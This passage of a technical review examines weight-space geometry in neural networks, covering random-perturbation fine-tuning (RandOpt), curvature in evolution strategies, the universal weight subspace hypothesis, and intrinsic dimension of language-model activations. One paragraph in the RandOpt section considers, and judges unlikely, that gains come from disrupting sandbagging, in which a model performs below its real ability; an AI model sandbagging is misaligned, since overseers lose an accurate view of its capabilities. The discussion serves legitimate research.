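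If accuracy rose at a constant rate in one direction, half of all random changes would raise it, in any number of dimensions. The largest model's share of 64 percent suggests that it lies in a dip, where most nearby models score higher, although that figure also includes changes that leave the score the same. The smallest model lies near a local peak, where almost every change lowers the score.

Pretraining seems to create these conditions. Random guessing around untrained weights achieved almost nothing at any model size. Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern with a small network that predicts the next value of a one-dimensional signal. After they pretrained it on several types of signal, such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves, small random changes to its weights produced many different plausible continuations, some better than the original network's. Without pretraining, small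 changes had almost no effect on the predictions. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted lines almost perfectly, so random changes could not improve it. Gan and Isola do not know whether varied training data also explains the effect in language models.

Most of the improved models are specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 random changes by their scores on each of seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. They measured specialisation as 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings, so 0 means that the same changes do best on every task and 1 means that the rankings are, on average, unrelated. Specialisation rose with model size, and the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others.

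This suggested a simple training method, which Gan and Isola call RandOpt. It makes 5,000 random changes, tests each resulting model on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50 and chooses each answer by a vote among their outputs. Gan and Isola compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, using the same amount of training computation. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

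| Task | Original model | Original model with voting | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 12.8 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| MATH-500 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 68.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.5 | 21.8 | 34.4 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| Programming | 69.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.9 |
| Putting story sentences in order | 54.7 | 57.3 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
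| Classifying chemical reactions | 38.5 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 42.3 |

RandOpt had the best score on all four mathematics tasks but on none of the other three. The comparison favours RandOpt because it uses 50 models for each answer, while PPO and GRPO use one. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, RandOpt reached 85 percent, compared with about 69 percent for PPO and GRPO. When PPO and GRPO also voted over 50 answers, they reached about 79 percent. RandOpt was much less effective when it kept only the best model.

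Many of the gains come from formatting. Gan and Isola examined the GSM8K results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a strict checker, which rejects a correct answer if the model puts it in the wrong place. RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points by fixing the format of answers that were already correct and 12.3 points by solving problems the original model had got wrong. It lost 0.7 points on problems the original had got right. Formatting therefore accounts for about 61 percent of the gross gain, and for a large part of GRPO's gain as well.

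Gan and Isola considered whether the noise improves performance only by disrupting sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. They think this is unlikely, partly because RandOpt also improved the OLMo 3 base model, whose training data and methods are public. They leave open how far random guessing can take a model beyond its existing abilities. The gains level off as the number of guesses and model size increase, so larger improvements may require searching further from the pretrained weights.

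### Low-dimensional curvature

Evolution strategies, a related training method, try random changes to the weights at each step, then move the weights towards the changes that earned more reward. Classical theory suggests the number of trials should grow with the number of weights, but about 30 trials per step are enough to fine-tune models with billions of weights.

In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that the reward has high curvature in only a few stiff directions, and that their number, k, does not grow in proportion to the number of weights, D. If a random change's components along these k directions alone determine whether it helps, its chance of helping depends on k and not on D. The other D − k components can then take any values, so each useful combination of the k components occurs throughout a flat set of D − k dimensions,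 and many very different changes to the weights can bring the same improvement.

They tested one consequence on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, using mathematics, science and common-sense questions. For each model and task, they made 240 random changes and estimated the average improvement from the best of N changes. At every model size, extra trials helped less beyond about 30 to 40, and larger models did not need more trials.

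This result fits the hypothesis but does not establish how many stiff directions there are, because Liang and colleagues did not measure the full curvature of the reward. If the reward rises smoothly in even one direction, the best of 30 small random changes moves uphill by about two standard deviations of the noise in that direction, whatever D is. Curvature offsets this gain with an average loss of half the noise variance times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The experiment suggests that this sum stays moderate as models grow. A few stiff directions among billions of flat ones would keep it moderate, and earlier studies of trained networks found a few large curvatures and many near zero. But the same total spread over many directions could produce the same result.

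The free directions still matter for training because noise accumulates in them. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that evolution strategies move a language model 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the direction of improvement. Isotropic noise would produce a ratio of this size. If the reward is roughly linear over the changes, the expected ratio is about √(D/N) for D weights and N trials, or about 15,000 for 7 billion weights and 30 trials. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that this drift makes training unstable, and confines the search to a small space built from useful directions. Both the drift and the improvement are consistent with concentration of measure. A random change is nearly orthogonal to the useful direction, but its component in that direction is the same size in any number of dimensions.

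The drift can eventually do harm, because free directions are not perfectly flat. Liang and colleagues found that reward often rose and then fell under fixed training settings, with both evolution strategies and GRPO. They reproduced this in a simple model with 16 stiff directions and 112 directions with one twentieth of the curvature. Training quickly improves the weights in the stiff directions, while noise slowly builds up in the others until it outweighs the gains.

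### What the training loss leaves undetermined

Researchers can sample randomly around trained weights to measure how common a behaviour is among nearby models, if they can test for that behaviour. The isotropic assumption is again correct because the researchers choose the noise. But the measured frequency describes only random changes, and further training by gradient descent does not move the weights at random. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), if fine-tuning updates were random and safe behaviour depended on a small set of weight directions, fine-tuning on an unrelated task would almost never disturb that behaviour, because the update would be nearly orthogonal to all of those directions. Real fine-tuning systematically violates this prediction.

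Low thresholds also do not show how the many solutions differ. Moving along some free directions does not change the network's behaviour. For example, in a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves every output of the network unchanged. Moving along other free directions changes the outputs, but only on inputs that the training data do not cover. The training loss is equally flat along both kinds of direction, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

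Gan and Isola's specialists suggest that differences of the latter kind are common. Pretraining averages the loss over a huge variety of text, and Gan and Isola point out that this average can be nearly flat around the final weights even where accuracy on individual tasks varies sharply. Their benchmarks measure skills and formatting, so the results don't show whether goals vary in the same way.

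## Whether separately trained networks share a small set of weight directions

A random slice of weight space often contains a good model, but the threshold training dimension does not show where ordinary training ends up. Trained weights could be scattered in every direction over the solution set, or cluster along a few directions that many models share. If they cluster, their distribution is far from isotropic, and an argument that treats trained models as random points in weight space must replace the full dimension D with a much smaller number.

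In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) propose that networks of the same architecture learn weights in a common low-dimensional subspace of each layer, largely regardless of their data and random starting weights. They base this hypothesis on more than 1,200 models. On their project page, they put the claim more strongly, writing that models trained on disjoint data "collapse into the same parametric subspace".

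### How the method counts directions

The method compares models of one architecture, one layer at a time. It usually skips the first and last layers, whose shapes depend on the task. For each remaining layer, Kaushik and colleagues

1. stack the weight matrices from all the models;
2. subtract a mean;
3. treat every row (or column) of every matrix as a data point, and find the principal axes of this cloud of points;
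4. keep a fixed number of axes, or the fewest that together hold a chosen share of the variance, such as 90 percent;
5. replace each model's weights with their projection onto those axes, add the mean back, and test the model again.

The paper's largest collection of adapters contains 500 LoRA corrections to the language model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task. The corrections have rank 16, so each layer's stack has 8,000 rows. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions held most of the variance.

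The shared directions lie in the space of rows, which is much smaller than weight space, and each model has its own coefficients for every row. In a 768 × 768 matrix, 16 shared row directions leave 768 × 16 = 12,288 coefficients that can differ between models. Some of the experiments also compress the columns this way, which reduces the number to 256 per matrix, but a network has dozens of matrices. Whole models that share a "16-dimensional" universal subspace can therefore still differ in thousands of ways.

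Counting each row as a data point, rather than each model, prevents a small collection of models from looking low-dimensional just because it is small. If each model were a single point in weight space, 50 models would span at most 49 directions around their mean, however different they were. There are enough rows to remove this limit. But the method does not measure how many ways whole models differ, and it misses any tendency for a change in one layer to accompany a change in another.

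### How well the projected models work

The strictest tests build the subspace from other models, then project the model under test onto it. The table gives average scores before and after projection. The adapters' score measures how closely their answers match the wording of reference answers, and the Inception Score measures the quality and variety of generated images.

| Models | Common pretrained start | Score | Original | Projected |
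|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Mistral-7B adapters | Yes | Match with reference answers | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| About 500 vision transformers | Yes | Accuracy, percent | 91.3 | 87.8 |
| 9 ResNet-50 image classifiers | No | Accuracy, percent | 81.0 | 77.9 |
| 20 StyleGAN2 image generators | A few | Inception Score | 3.208 | 3.204 |

The adapters' score rose with the number of other adapters used to compute the subspace, from 55.8 with 50 adapters to 66.1 with 150, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. If every adapter used the same 16 directions, 50 adapters should be enough to find them, since they supply 800 rows per layer. The slow improvement suggests that the adapters only partly share their directions. They do share some, because projecting onto the directions left after removing the main ones gave far worse results.

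Kaushik and colleagues also froze the shared directions and trained only the coefficients on new tasks. Training about 10,000 coefficients instead of a vision transformer's 86 million weights gave 96.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.0 percent for full training, and 90.1 percent on a set of flower photographs, compared with 98.8. These results are weaker evidence for shared directions than they appear, since fine-tuning can also succeed in a random subspace with a few thousand dimensions or fewer. The right comparison would be a random subspace of the same size.

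For the 50 fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B, the evidence for a shared subspace is the steep drop in variance after the first few principal axes. Kaushik and colleagues point out that most axes have eigenvalues below 0.001. If these are shares of the total variance, that is little evidence by itself, because variance spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions would give every axis about 0.00024.

The nine ResNet-50 networks are a better test of universality because each started from its own random weights and learned from a different dataset, with subjects ranging from faces to medical scans. But the method compares very little of each network. Many of ResNet-50's filters are 3 × 3 grids of weights, and Kaushik and colleagues treat each grid as a data point, so the ambient dimension is only 9. Most of the other filters are single weights, which the method cannot compress.

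ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million of these grids. The version that keeps 80 percent of the variance has 2.1 million free coefficients, or about 1.7 per grid. Keeping 60 percent takes about one per grid. If the weights were isotropic, one direction out of nine would hold only 11 percent of the variance, so separately trained networks do favour the same few filter shapes. But the subspace doesn't limit how a network combines those shapes, and most of the network's adjustable numbers are in those combinations. The analysis of the image generators is of the same kind and has the same limitation.

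### Variance and behaviour

The share of variance kept is a poor guide to how much of a network's behaviour is preserved. When Kaushik and colleagues kept 60 percent of the variance in the ResNets, accuracy fell from 81.0 to 56.7 percent. Accuracy was 70.0 percent when they kept 70 percent of the variance, and 80.4 percent when they kept 90 percent.

A network's outputs can also change while its average score stays good. The projected image generators kept their Inception Score, but their images differed from the originals by about 10 percent of the brightness range at a typical pixel. In another test, 20 networks each learned from scratch to generate points on one three-dimensional shape. With 95 percent of the variance kept, the measured distance between the generated points and the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087.

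Variance measures how much weights differ, not how those differences affect behaviour. A rare behaviour could depend on directions that account for very little of the variance. Similarly, LoRA's intruder dimensions were related to forgetting but not to accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

### How much comes from a common starting point

Under lukeplato's Hacker News post *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (2025), a commenter called modeless objected that the 500 vision transformers are all fine-tuned versions of one base model, which would make the subspace universal only to that model. The model list in Kaushik and colleagues' appendix supports this, since its caption describes the vision transformers as fine-tuned and names a single pretrained transformer. The Mistral adapters also share one base model, and the LLaMA models share another. Only about 50 of the more than 1,200 models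 clearly had separate random starts.

The way the method subtracts the mean can make this problem worse when it compresses only the rows of a matrix. The mean is then a single average row, and subtracting it leaves nearly all of the pretrained weights in place. The stack therefore contains hundreds of near-copies of the same matrix, and the main axes largely describe that matrix. When the method compresses rows and columns together, the mean is the average matrix, and subtracting it removes the shared pretrained weights.

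The adapters avoid this problem because they contain only the changes to the base model, but their shared directions could come from how they were initialized. In each correction BA, the matrix A starts out random. If all 500 adapters began with the same A and training changed it little, its 16 rows would reappear in every adapter and produce 16 shared directions whatever the tasks were. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge a related ambiguity, that many different pairs of B and A give the same product. Their analysis therefore describes the stored factors and not the change to the model.

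The models in a collection may also be less varied than you would expect from their number. More than half of the roughly 200 GPT-2 models listed in the appendix come from one user account and are named after the same 16 software projects.

In their main theorem, Kaushik and colleagues bound the error in estimating the top k shared directions from a sample of T tasks. The part of the error that comes from having few tasks shrinks like 1/√T. They state that the theorem does not imply that the remaining directions hold little variance, which a low-rank shared subspace would require, and that their analysis "does not prove universality for the networks we study".

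A second theorem does imply that two separately trained networks will have similar subspaces, if both learn from the same distribution of data and training selects the main directions of each layer's inputs. Kaushik and colleagues say that proving the second assumption for broad classes of nonlinear networks is an open problem.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute in its present form. Kaushik and colleagues suppose that each architecture has an ideal subspace, which larger and better collections of models approximate more closely. They score each collection based on the number of models and signs of training quality in their weights. The nine ResNets score only 0.018, so they treat the accuracy of the projected versions as a lower bound. This lets them count a good reconstruction as support for the hypothesis and attribute a bad one to a poor collection.

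No one yet seems to have independently replicated the finding with many separately trained networks. *Position* (2026), which advocates training AI systems to generate network weights, cites the finding but calls it "still preliminary". *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) also arrives at the number 16, but for features that different image-recognition networks share. Those features are in activation space, so the match does not confirm anything about weights.

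### Gradients that point along a few steep directions

Earlier research looked for low dimension in the path that weights take during training. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied image classifiers with ten classes. During training they computed the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the training loss curves in every direction. The loss curved sharply in about ten directions, one for each class, and had almost no curvature in the rest. After a short period of training, nearly all of the gradient's squared length lay in these ten directions. They changed little from then on, while the ten directions with the next highest curvature kept changing.

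Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning may happen mostly in this tiny subspace. For a small enough step, the loss decreases in proportion to the squared length of the gradient, so the subspace's ten directions should account for nearly all of that decrease.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by removing parts of each update. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the component in the steep directions, but training worked as well as before when they removed that component. They found similar behaviour with large learning rates, momentum and adaptive optimisers, and call the gradient's alignment with the steep directions spurious.

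A loss with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the loss be 50x² + ½y², which forms a valley that is steep along x and gentle along y. At x = 0.1 and y = 3, the gradient is (10, 3), with 92 percent of its squared length along x. But the x term contributes only 0.5 to the loss, while the y term contributes 4.5. A step of 0.02 times the gradient moves x from 0.1 to −0.1, across the valley to the same height on the other side, and the next step moves it back. The same step lowers y from 3 to 2.94, and y keeps falling. The small-step assumption fails along x, where it predicts that one step will lower the loss by 2, four times as much as the x term contributes.

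*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) works out the general case for bowl-shaped quadratic losses with random gradient noise. If the steep directions are much steeper than the others, then for a range of step sizes, updates along the steep directions raise the loss on average and updates along the others lower it. The paper's results on how the alignment changes during training assume that steep directions make up a fixed share of all directions, whereas real classifiers have about ten steep directions among many thousands.

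Later experiments confirm the main finding:

- *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the steep component from the start of training. Accuracy was often as good as with ordinary SGD or better, but training frequently became unstable at larger learning rates.
- *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two components separately. The size of the steep component mainly affected stability, and the size of the rest mainly affected speed.
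- *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same division when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them.

The original idea holds for some simple models. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) proves that in certain classification problems the weights, not just the gradient, move into the subspace of highest curvature and stay there.

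The gradient's direction is therefore a poor predictor of where training takes a deep network's weights, but the path could still be low-dimensional. Removing ten directions from a network with 200,000 weights leaves 199,990, and these experiments do not measure how many of those training uses. The low-dimensional slices that Larsen and colleagues built from an earlier run suggest that a single run uses few, though another run could use different ones.

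### Similar predictions from different weights

Networks with different architectures have no common weight space, but researchers can compare their predictions. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) represents a network by the probabilities it assigns to each class for every image in a dataset. Each network is then a point in a space of about a million to a hundred million dimensions, and the point moves during training. Networks with many different architectures, sizes, optimisers and starting weights followed paths on the same low-dimensional manifold (a surface that may be curved).

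Some of this similarity is expected. All the networks start with uninformative predictions and train towards the same correct answers, so their paths should start and end close together. The similarity in between is more informative, because the networks could have learned the images in very different orders. But the result covers only predictions on the chosen images. Since many weight settings give the same predictions, it does not imply that the networks have similar weights or would make similar predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

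### Fine-tunes and independent runs

There is good evidence that the weights of models fine-tuned from one base have a strongly non-isotropic distribution. They cluster around the base model's weights, and the changes made by fine-tuning have enough in common for one set of directions to serve hundreds of tasks. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses this inherited structure to trace a model's ancestry from its weights. Its measure of shared ancestry still works after several kinds of further training. The clustering is a matter of degree, however, since a finer measure of how well the subspaces line up distinguishes models that share a base but were fine-tuned on different amounts of data.

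A shared direction also need not correspond to a single trait. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* looked for weight directions that affect only the safety of a fine-tuned model's behaviour, but found that the subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour in general.

There is good evidence that networks trained from separate random starts learn similar filter shapes and make similar predictions, but not that their weights lie in a shared low-dimensional subspace. One obstacle is that the units in a hidden layer have no fixed order. Swapping two units, along with their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so two networks can compute the same function with weights that look unrelated.

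Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured how much of a network's random initialization survives training. They trained a network with 4,810 weights to recognise handwritten digits and calculated how a small change to each starting weight would alter every final weight. Training preserved the change almost exactly along about 3,000 directions, magnified it along roughly 500, and partly cancelled it along about 750.

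The 3,000 untouched directions overlapped far more than expected by chance between networks with different random starts. They still did when Belrose and Scherlis shuffled the training labels. The untouched directions almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the images with white noise, so they seem to depend mainly on the structure of the inputs. Training still worked when it was confined to about 300 of the directions in which it cancels changes. When confined to the untouched directions, it failed until the subspace had about 4,000 dimensions, which is most of the network's dimensions.

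These separately trained networks share a large subspace, made up of the directions along which training doesn't move the weights. Each network keeps its random initial values along those directions, so two networks differ there as much after training as before. Training moves the weights along fewer directions, but the final weights as a whole still vary in thousands of independent ways.

The leftover variation has almost no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test images. On white noise, changes along the untouched directions affected the predictions about as much as changes along the others, and on images with inverted colours the difference between the two was also much smaller than on ordinary images. Belrose and Scherlis obtained these results with very small networks. Nobody has measured this on a large language model, where the full calculation would take far too much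 computation.

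## The dimension of learned representations

Networks with very different weights can make nearly the same predictions, so low dimension may be easier to find in activations than in weights. Researchers run a trained network on thousands of inputs and record one layer's activations for each input as a point in activation space. For a language model, they usually record the activations at the last token of a passage, because only those can reflect the whole passage. The representation dimension is the number of independent ways in which these points vary, and it depends on the inputs as well as the network.

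### Two ways to measure it

Linear measures of dimension are computed from the covariance matrix. One is the participation ratio, which determines the typical cosine between two random points. Another common measure is the number of principal axes needed to account for 90 or 99 percent of the variance.

Nearest-neighbour measures use the distances between points instead. The most common is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second-nearest, r₂. Suppose the data evenly fill a d-dimensional surface near some point. Draw a ball around the point that just reaches the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball, and a ball with a radius μ times smaller has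 only μ<sup>−d</sup> of the volume. The ratio r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds μ with probability μ<sup>−d</sup>, and the share of points with a ratio of at most μ is

F(μ) = 1 − μ<sup>−d</sup>.

This formula contains neither the ambient dimension nor the density of the points. At the median ratio F is one half, which gives a shortcut that appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026):

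d = log 2 / log μ.

For example, if five points have ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.07, 1.12 and 1.30, the median is 1.07 and the estimated dimension is about 10. Real analyses use thousands of points, and Facco and colleagues fit the formula to the smallest 90 percent of the ratios instead of using just the median. On 2,500 points from a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, their method estimated a dimension of 2.01.

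| Dimension | Median ratio r₂/r₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.072 |
| 20 | 1.035 |
| 100 | 1.007 |
| 1,000 | 1.0007 |

In high dimensions the two distances become almost equal, which is a form of concentration. A tiny distortion in them can then greatly change the estimate.

Linear and nearest-neighbour measures can give very different dimensions for the same data. One example is a curve whose points have the 200 coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 100t and sin 100t, all divided by 10, where t is a random angle. Since t fixes all the coordinates, the curve has dimension 1, and TwoNN gives about 1 if the sample is dense enough. But the curve bends so much that its variance is equal in all 200 directions. Its participation ratio is therefore 200, and two random points on it have a typical cosine of 0.07, the same as for an isotropic cloud in 200 dimensions.

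Most pairs of points can therefore be nearly orthogonal even when the nearest-neighbour dimension is low, though a low dimension can make exceptions more common. About one pair in 170 on this curve has a cosine above 0.5, because their values of t are close. For directions spread evenly over 200 dimensions, the chance of a cosine above 0.5 is at most about 1 in 70 billion.

### Results across layers and during training

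Ansuini, Laio and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), applying TwoNN to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers, reaching 100 to 120 in two of the three families of networks, then fell steadily to between 12 and 25 in the last hidden layer. Networks with lower values there made fewer errors on new images.

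Ansuini and colleagues also compared the two kinds of measure in the last hidden layer of one network, where TwoNN gave about 18 but capturing 90 percent of the variance took about 200 principal axes. TwoNN gave a far higher figure for points drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix as the activations, so the covariance matrix alone could not explain the low estimate. They concluded that the activations lie on a curved surface. However, *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) measured the curvature directly and found it small in the hidden layers and about ten times larger at the output. The gap between 18 and 200 may also arise because images of different classes form separate clusters, which together can span many linear directions even if each is flat and narrow.

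Valeriani and colleagues extended this work in 2023 to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Working mainly with models of images and proteins, they found that intrinsic dimension had an early peak followed by a valley. They made only a preliminary check on one language model. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models, each with about 7 billion weights and layers 4,096 units wide. They gave the models 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts. The estimated intrinsic dimension was in the tens throughout, with a peak that usually began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20.

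The peak seems to reflect language processing, because it disappeared when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words and was absent from untrained models. Around the peak, small classifiers that read the activations became good at detecting ungrammatical or incoherent sentences, while information about sentence length faded. Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better. These findings are correlational, and Cheng and colleagues leave to future work whether the extra dimensions cause the better processing.

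Later studies found similar numbers:

- *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates mostly between 5 and 38 in models whose layers are 768 to 4,096 units wide.
- *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found peaks of about 19 to 22 in six smaller models, or 1 to 3 percent of the width.
- *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the peak in the middle layers and found a second one near the output in some models.

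Linear measures give much higher dimensions for the same models. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) compared models of many sizes. The TwoNN estimate stayed in the tens however wide the model was, while the linear measure, the number of axes needed to explain 99 percent of the variance, grew in proportion to the width and reached the thousands. Shuffling the words lowered the TwoNN estimate but raised the linear one.

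The estimates also change during training. Cheng and colleagues found that the peak grew as training continued. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found that the first phase of the abstraction process became compressed into fewer layers. Lee and colleagues found that the estimate dropped sharply during roughly the first thousand training steps, just as the models began to improve at language tasks.

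Fine-tuning can change the dimension for one kind of text and barely change it for others. *Less is More* (2025) computed a TwoNN estimate around each token, using its 128 nearest neighbours, before and after fine-tuning a RoBERTa model on dialogues about services such as hotel bookings. The average estimate fell by 1.19 standard deviations on new dialogues from the same collection, but changed by 0.1 or less on Wikipedia and Reddit text. A dimension measured on one kind of input therefore gives little information about how the model represents another kind.

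The same study trained a tiny transformer to add numbers modulo 197, a task on which networks can memorise the training examples long before they generalise. In the runs that eventually generalised, the local dimension of the training data began to fall at about the time accuracy on new examples began to rise. So in these experiments, a low dimension came from learning and not just from the inputs.

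### What the estimates measure

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) casts doubt on the usual reading of the layer profiles. It proves that Lipschitz functions, which include almost every component of a neural network, cannot raise the dimension of the data. For instance, a layer can fold or flatten a two-dimensional sheet but cannot turn it into a solid. The true dimension therefore never increases from one layer to the next, yet published estimates nearly always rise in the early layers. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because a finite number of possible passages produces a finite number of points.

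Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not indicate the true dimension, even in relative terms. They find that the profiles closely resemble the entropy of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, which is high when many directions share the variance and low when a few dominate. On this view, the early rise means that variance is spreading over more directions.

Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same amount for every pixel. This stretched the data along one direction, and the TwoNN estimate for the images fell from about 13 to 3. In a network trained on these images, the estimate rose and then fell across the layers, as it does in larger networks, whereas a network trained on the original images had shown no early rise. Early layers may therefore raise the estimate by shrinking a large but irrelevant source of variation. *How Deep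 Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) notes that stretching one coordinate enough brings the measured dimension down to 1.

The estimates are still useful, because the theorem concerns structure at arbitrarily small distances. Facco and colleagues sampled a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. With about a thousand points, neighbours were far enough apart for the noise to be negligible, and TwoNN gave 2. The estimate rose when they sampled many more points, because neighbours were closer together. An estimate of 2 is a useful count of the directions in which the data vary noticeably, but it is incomplete without the distance at which it applies. For this reason, *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gride, an extension of TwoNN that uses more distant neighbours, so researchers can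 check whether the estimate is stable across scales.

The measured dimension also depends on the composition of the sample. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared passages ending in nouns with passages ending in prepositions. The nouns appeared to have a much higher dimension in almost every layer of Qwen3-8B, but the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and about 43 different prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 different words of each type, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

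The reversal occurs because passages that end in the same word cluster in activation space. With 10,000 passages and a neighbourhood of 128 points, a point's neighbours can all share its last word only if the sample has fewer than about 78 different last words. In that case, the estimate measures how one word's representation varies with context. With more distinct words, the neighbourhood has to include other words, and the estimate starts to reflect differences between words. The original comparison had measured variation between words for the nouns and mostly variation within words for the prepositions.

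Estimators also make errors on data whose true dimension is known. *HomID* (Das, Iosue and Albert, 2025) tested six estimators on five families of curved surfaces that bend more in some directions than in others. TwoNN had the lowest average error, 11.5 percent. A method based on counting pairs of nearby points was off by 75 percent on average. DANCo, which relies on concentration of measure, had errors below 20 percent on four families but 547 percent on the fifth. Most methods did worse on these surfaces than on spheres of the same dimension, which suggests that tests on spheres overstate their reliability.

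An error of 10 or 15 percent would not matter here, because the gap is between tens and thousands. A more serious problem is that nearest-neighbour methods underestimate high dimensions, and Schulte and Rügamer found that this bias grows sharply with the true dimension. Ansuini and colleagues treat any TwoNN value above about 20 as a lower bound, and many of the published peaks exceed that. But the bias cannot fully explain the low estimates, because the same method gave much higher values for the artificial Gaussian data. The published figures are best read as evidence that, at the sampled scale, nearby activations vary mainly along tens of dimensions. Small differences between two models or two kinds of text mean little unless the samples match.

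### A shared mean and a few large coordinates

Whether activations are nearly orthogonal depends on their linear spectrum, and transformer activations are far from isotropic. Schulte and Rügamer measured the average cosine between the activations for different Wikipedia passages and found about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model, at nearly every layer. In an isotropic cloud with 4,096 dimensions, the cosines would average zero and have a typical size of 0.016.

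Much of this similarity comes from a shared mean. If the activations have similar lengths, the mean accounts for about 80 percent of their squared length in the Pythia model and about 20 percent in the other two. Subtracting the mean can still leave large individual cosines, some positive and some negative, if a few directions hold most of the remaining variance.

Sometimes these directions are single coordinates. Suppose one coordinate out of 4,096 holds half of the variance and the others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then 4 and the typical cosine is 0.5. Without that coordinate, the participation ratio would be 4,095. Researchers therefore sometimes remove such outliers before comparing activations. For example, *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the five coordinates with the highest variance. Whether this is appropriate depends on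 the purpose of the comparison, since a coordinate that dominates the cosines may or may not have much effect on the model's behaviour.

Lee and colleagues' results give some idea of how much anisotropy remains after centering, because the participation ratio is computed from a covariance matrix, which already leaves out the mean. For sentences built from a fixed template, the participation ratio was even lower than the TwoNN estimate. Lee and colleagues chose not to interpret this, since a surface cannot have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it. But the two results are compatible, because the participation ratio can be smaller than the dimension of that space. It gives little weight to directions with low variance, which can still affect the distances between neighbours.

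Participation ratios of 10 and 30 imply typical cosines of 0.32 and 0.18, both much larger than the 0.016 expected for random directions in the full space. Centered activations can therefore be much more alike, or more nearly opposite, than random directions would be. The template probably contributes to this, because sentences with the same structure vary less than ordinary text. The low-variance directions still matter, since as many axes as the participation ratio held only 60 to 80 percent of the variance, and reaching 99 percent took thousands.

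### Many feature directions in a narrow cloud

The superposition hypothesis gives another reason to expect networks to make heavy use of high-dimensional geometry. According to the hypothesis, a layer can represent many more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and these directions are nearly orthogonal. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that very small artificial networks learned to store more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active.

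The cap estimate shows how many nearly orthogonal directions can fit in D dimensions. M random directions form about M²/2 pairs, and each pair has a cosine beyond ±t with probability at most 2·exp(−Dt²/2). The expected number of such pairs stays below one as long as M is less than exp(Dt²/4). With 4,096 dimensions and t = 0.1, that allows about 28,000 directions, seven times the number of units. With t = 0.2, it allows more than 10<sup>17</sup>. Training might fit in even more, because it does not have to choose directions at random.

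This only works if few features are active at once. A network can read a feature by taking the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction, but every other active feature adds a small error. If s other features are active with equal strength and their directions are random, the combined error is typically √(s/D) times the strength of one feature. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.07 for 20 other active features and about 0.5 for a thousand, which makes the reading unreliable.

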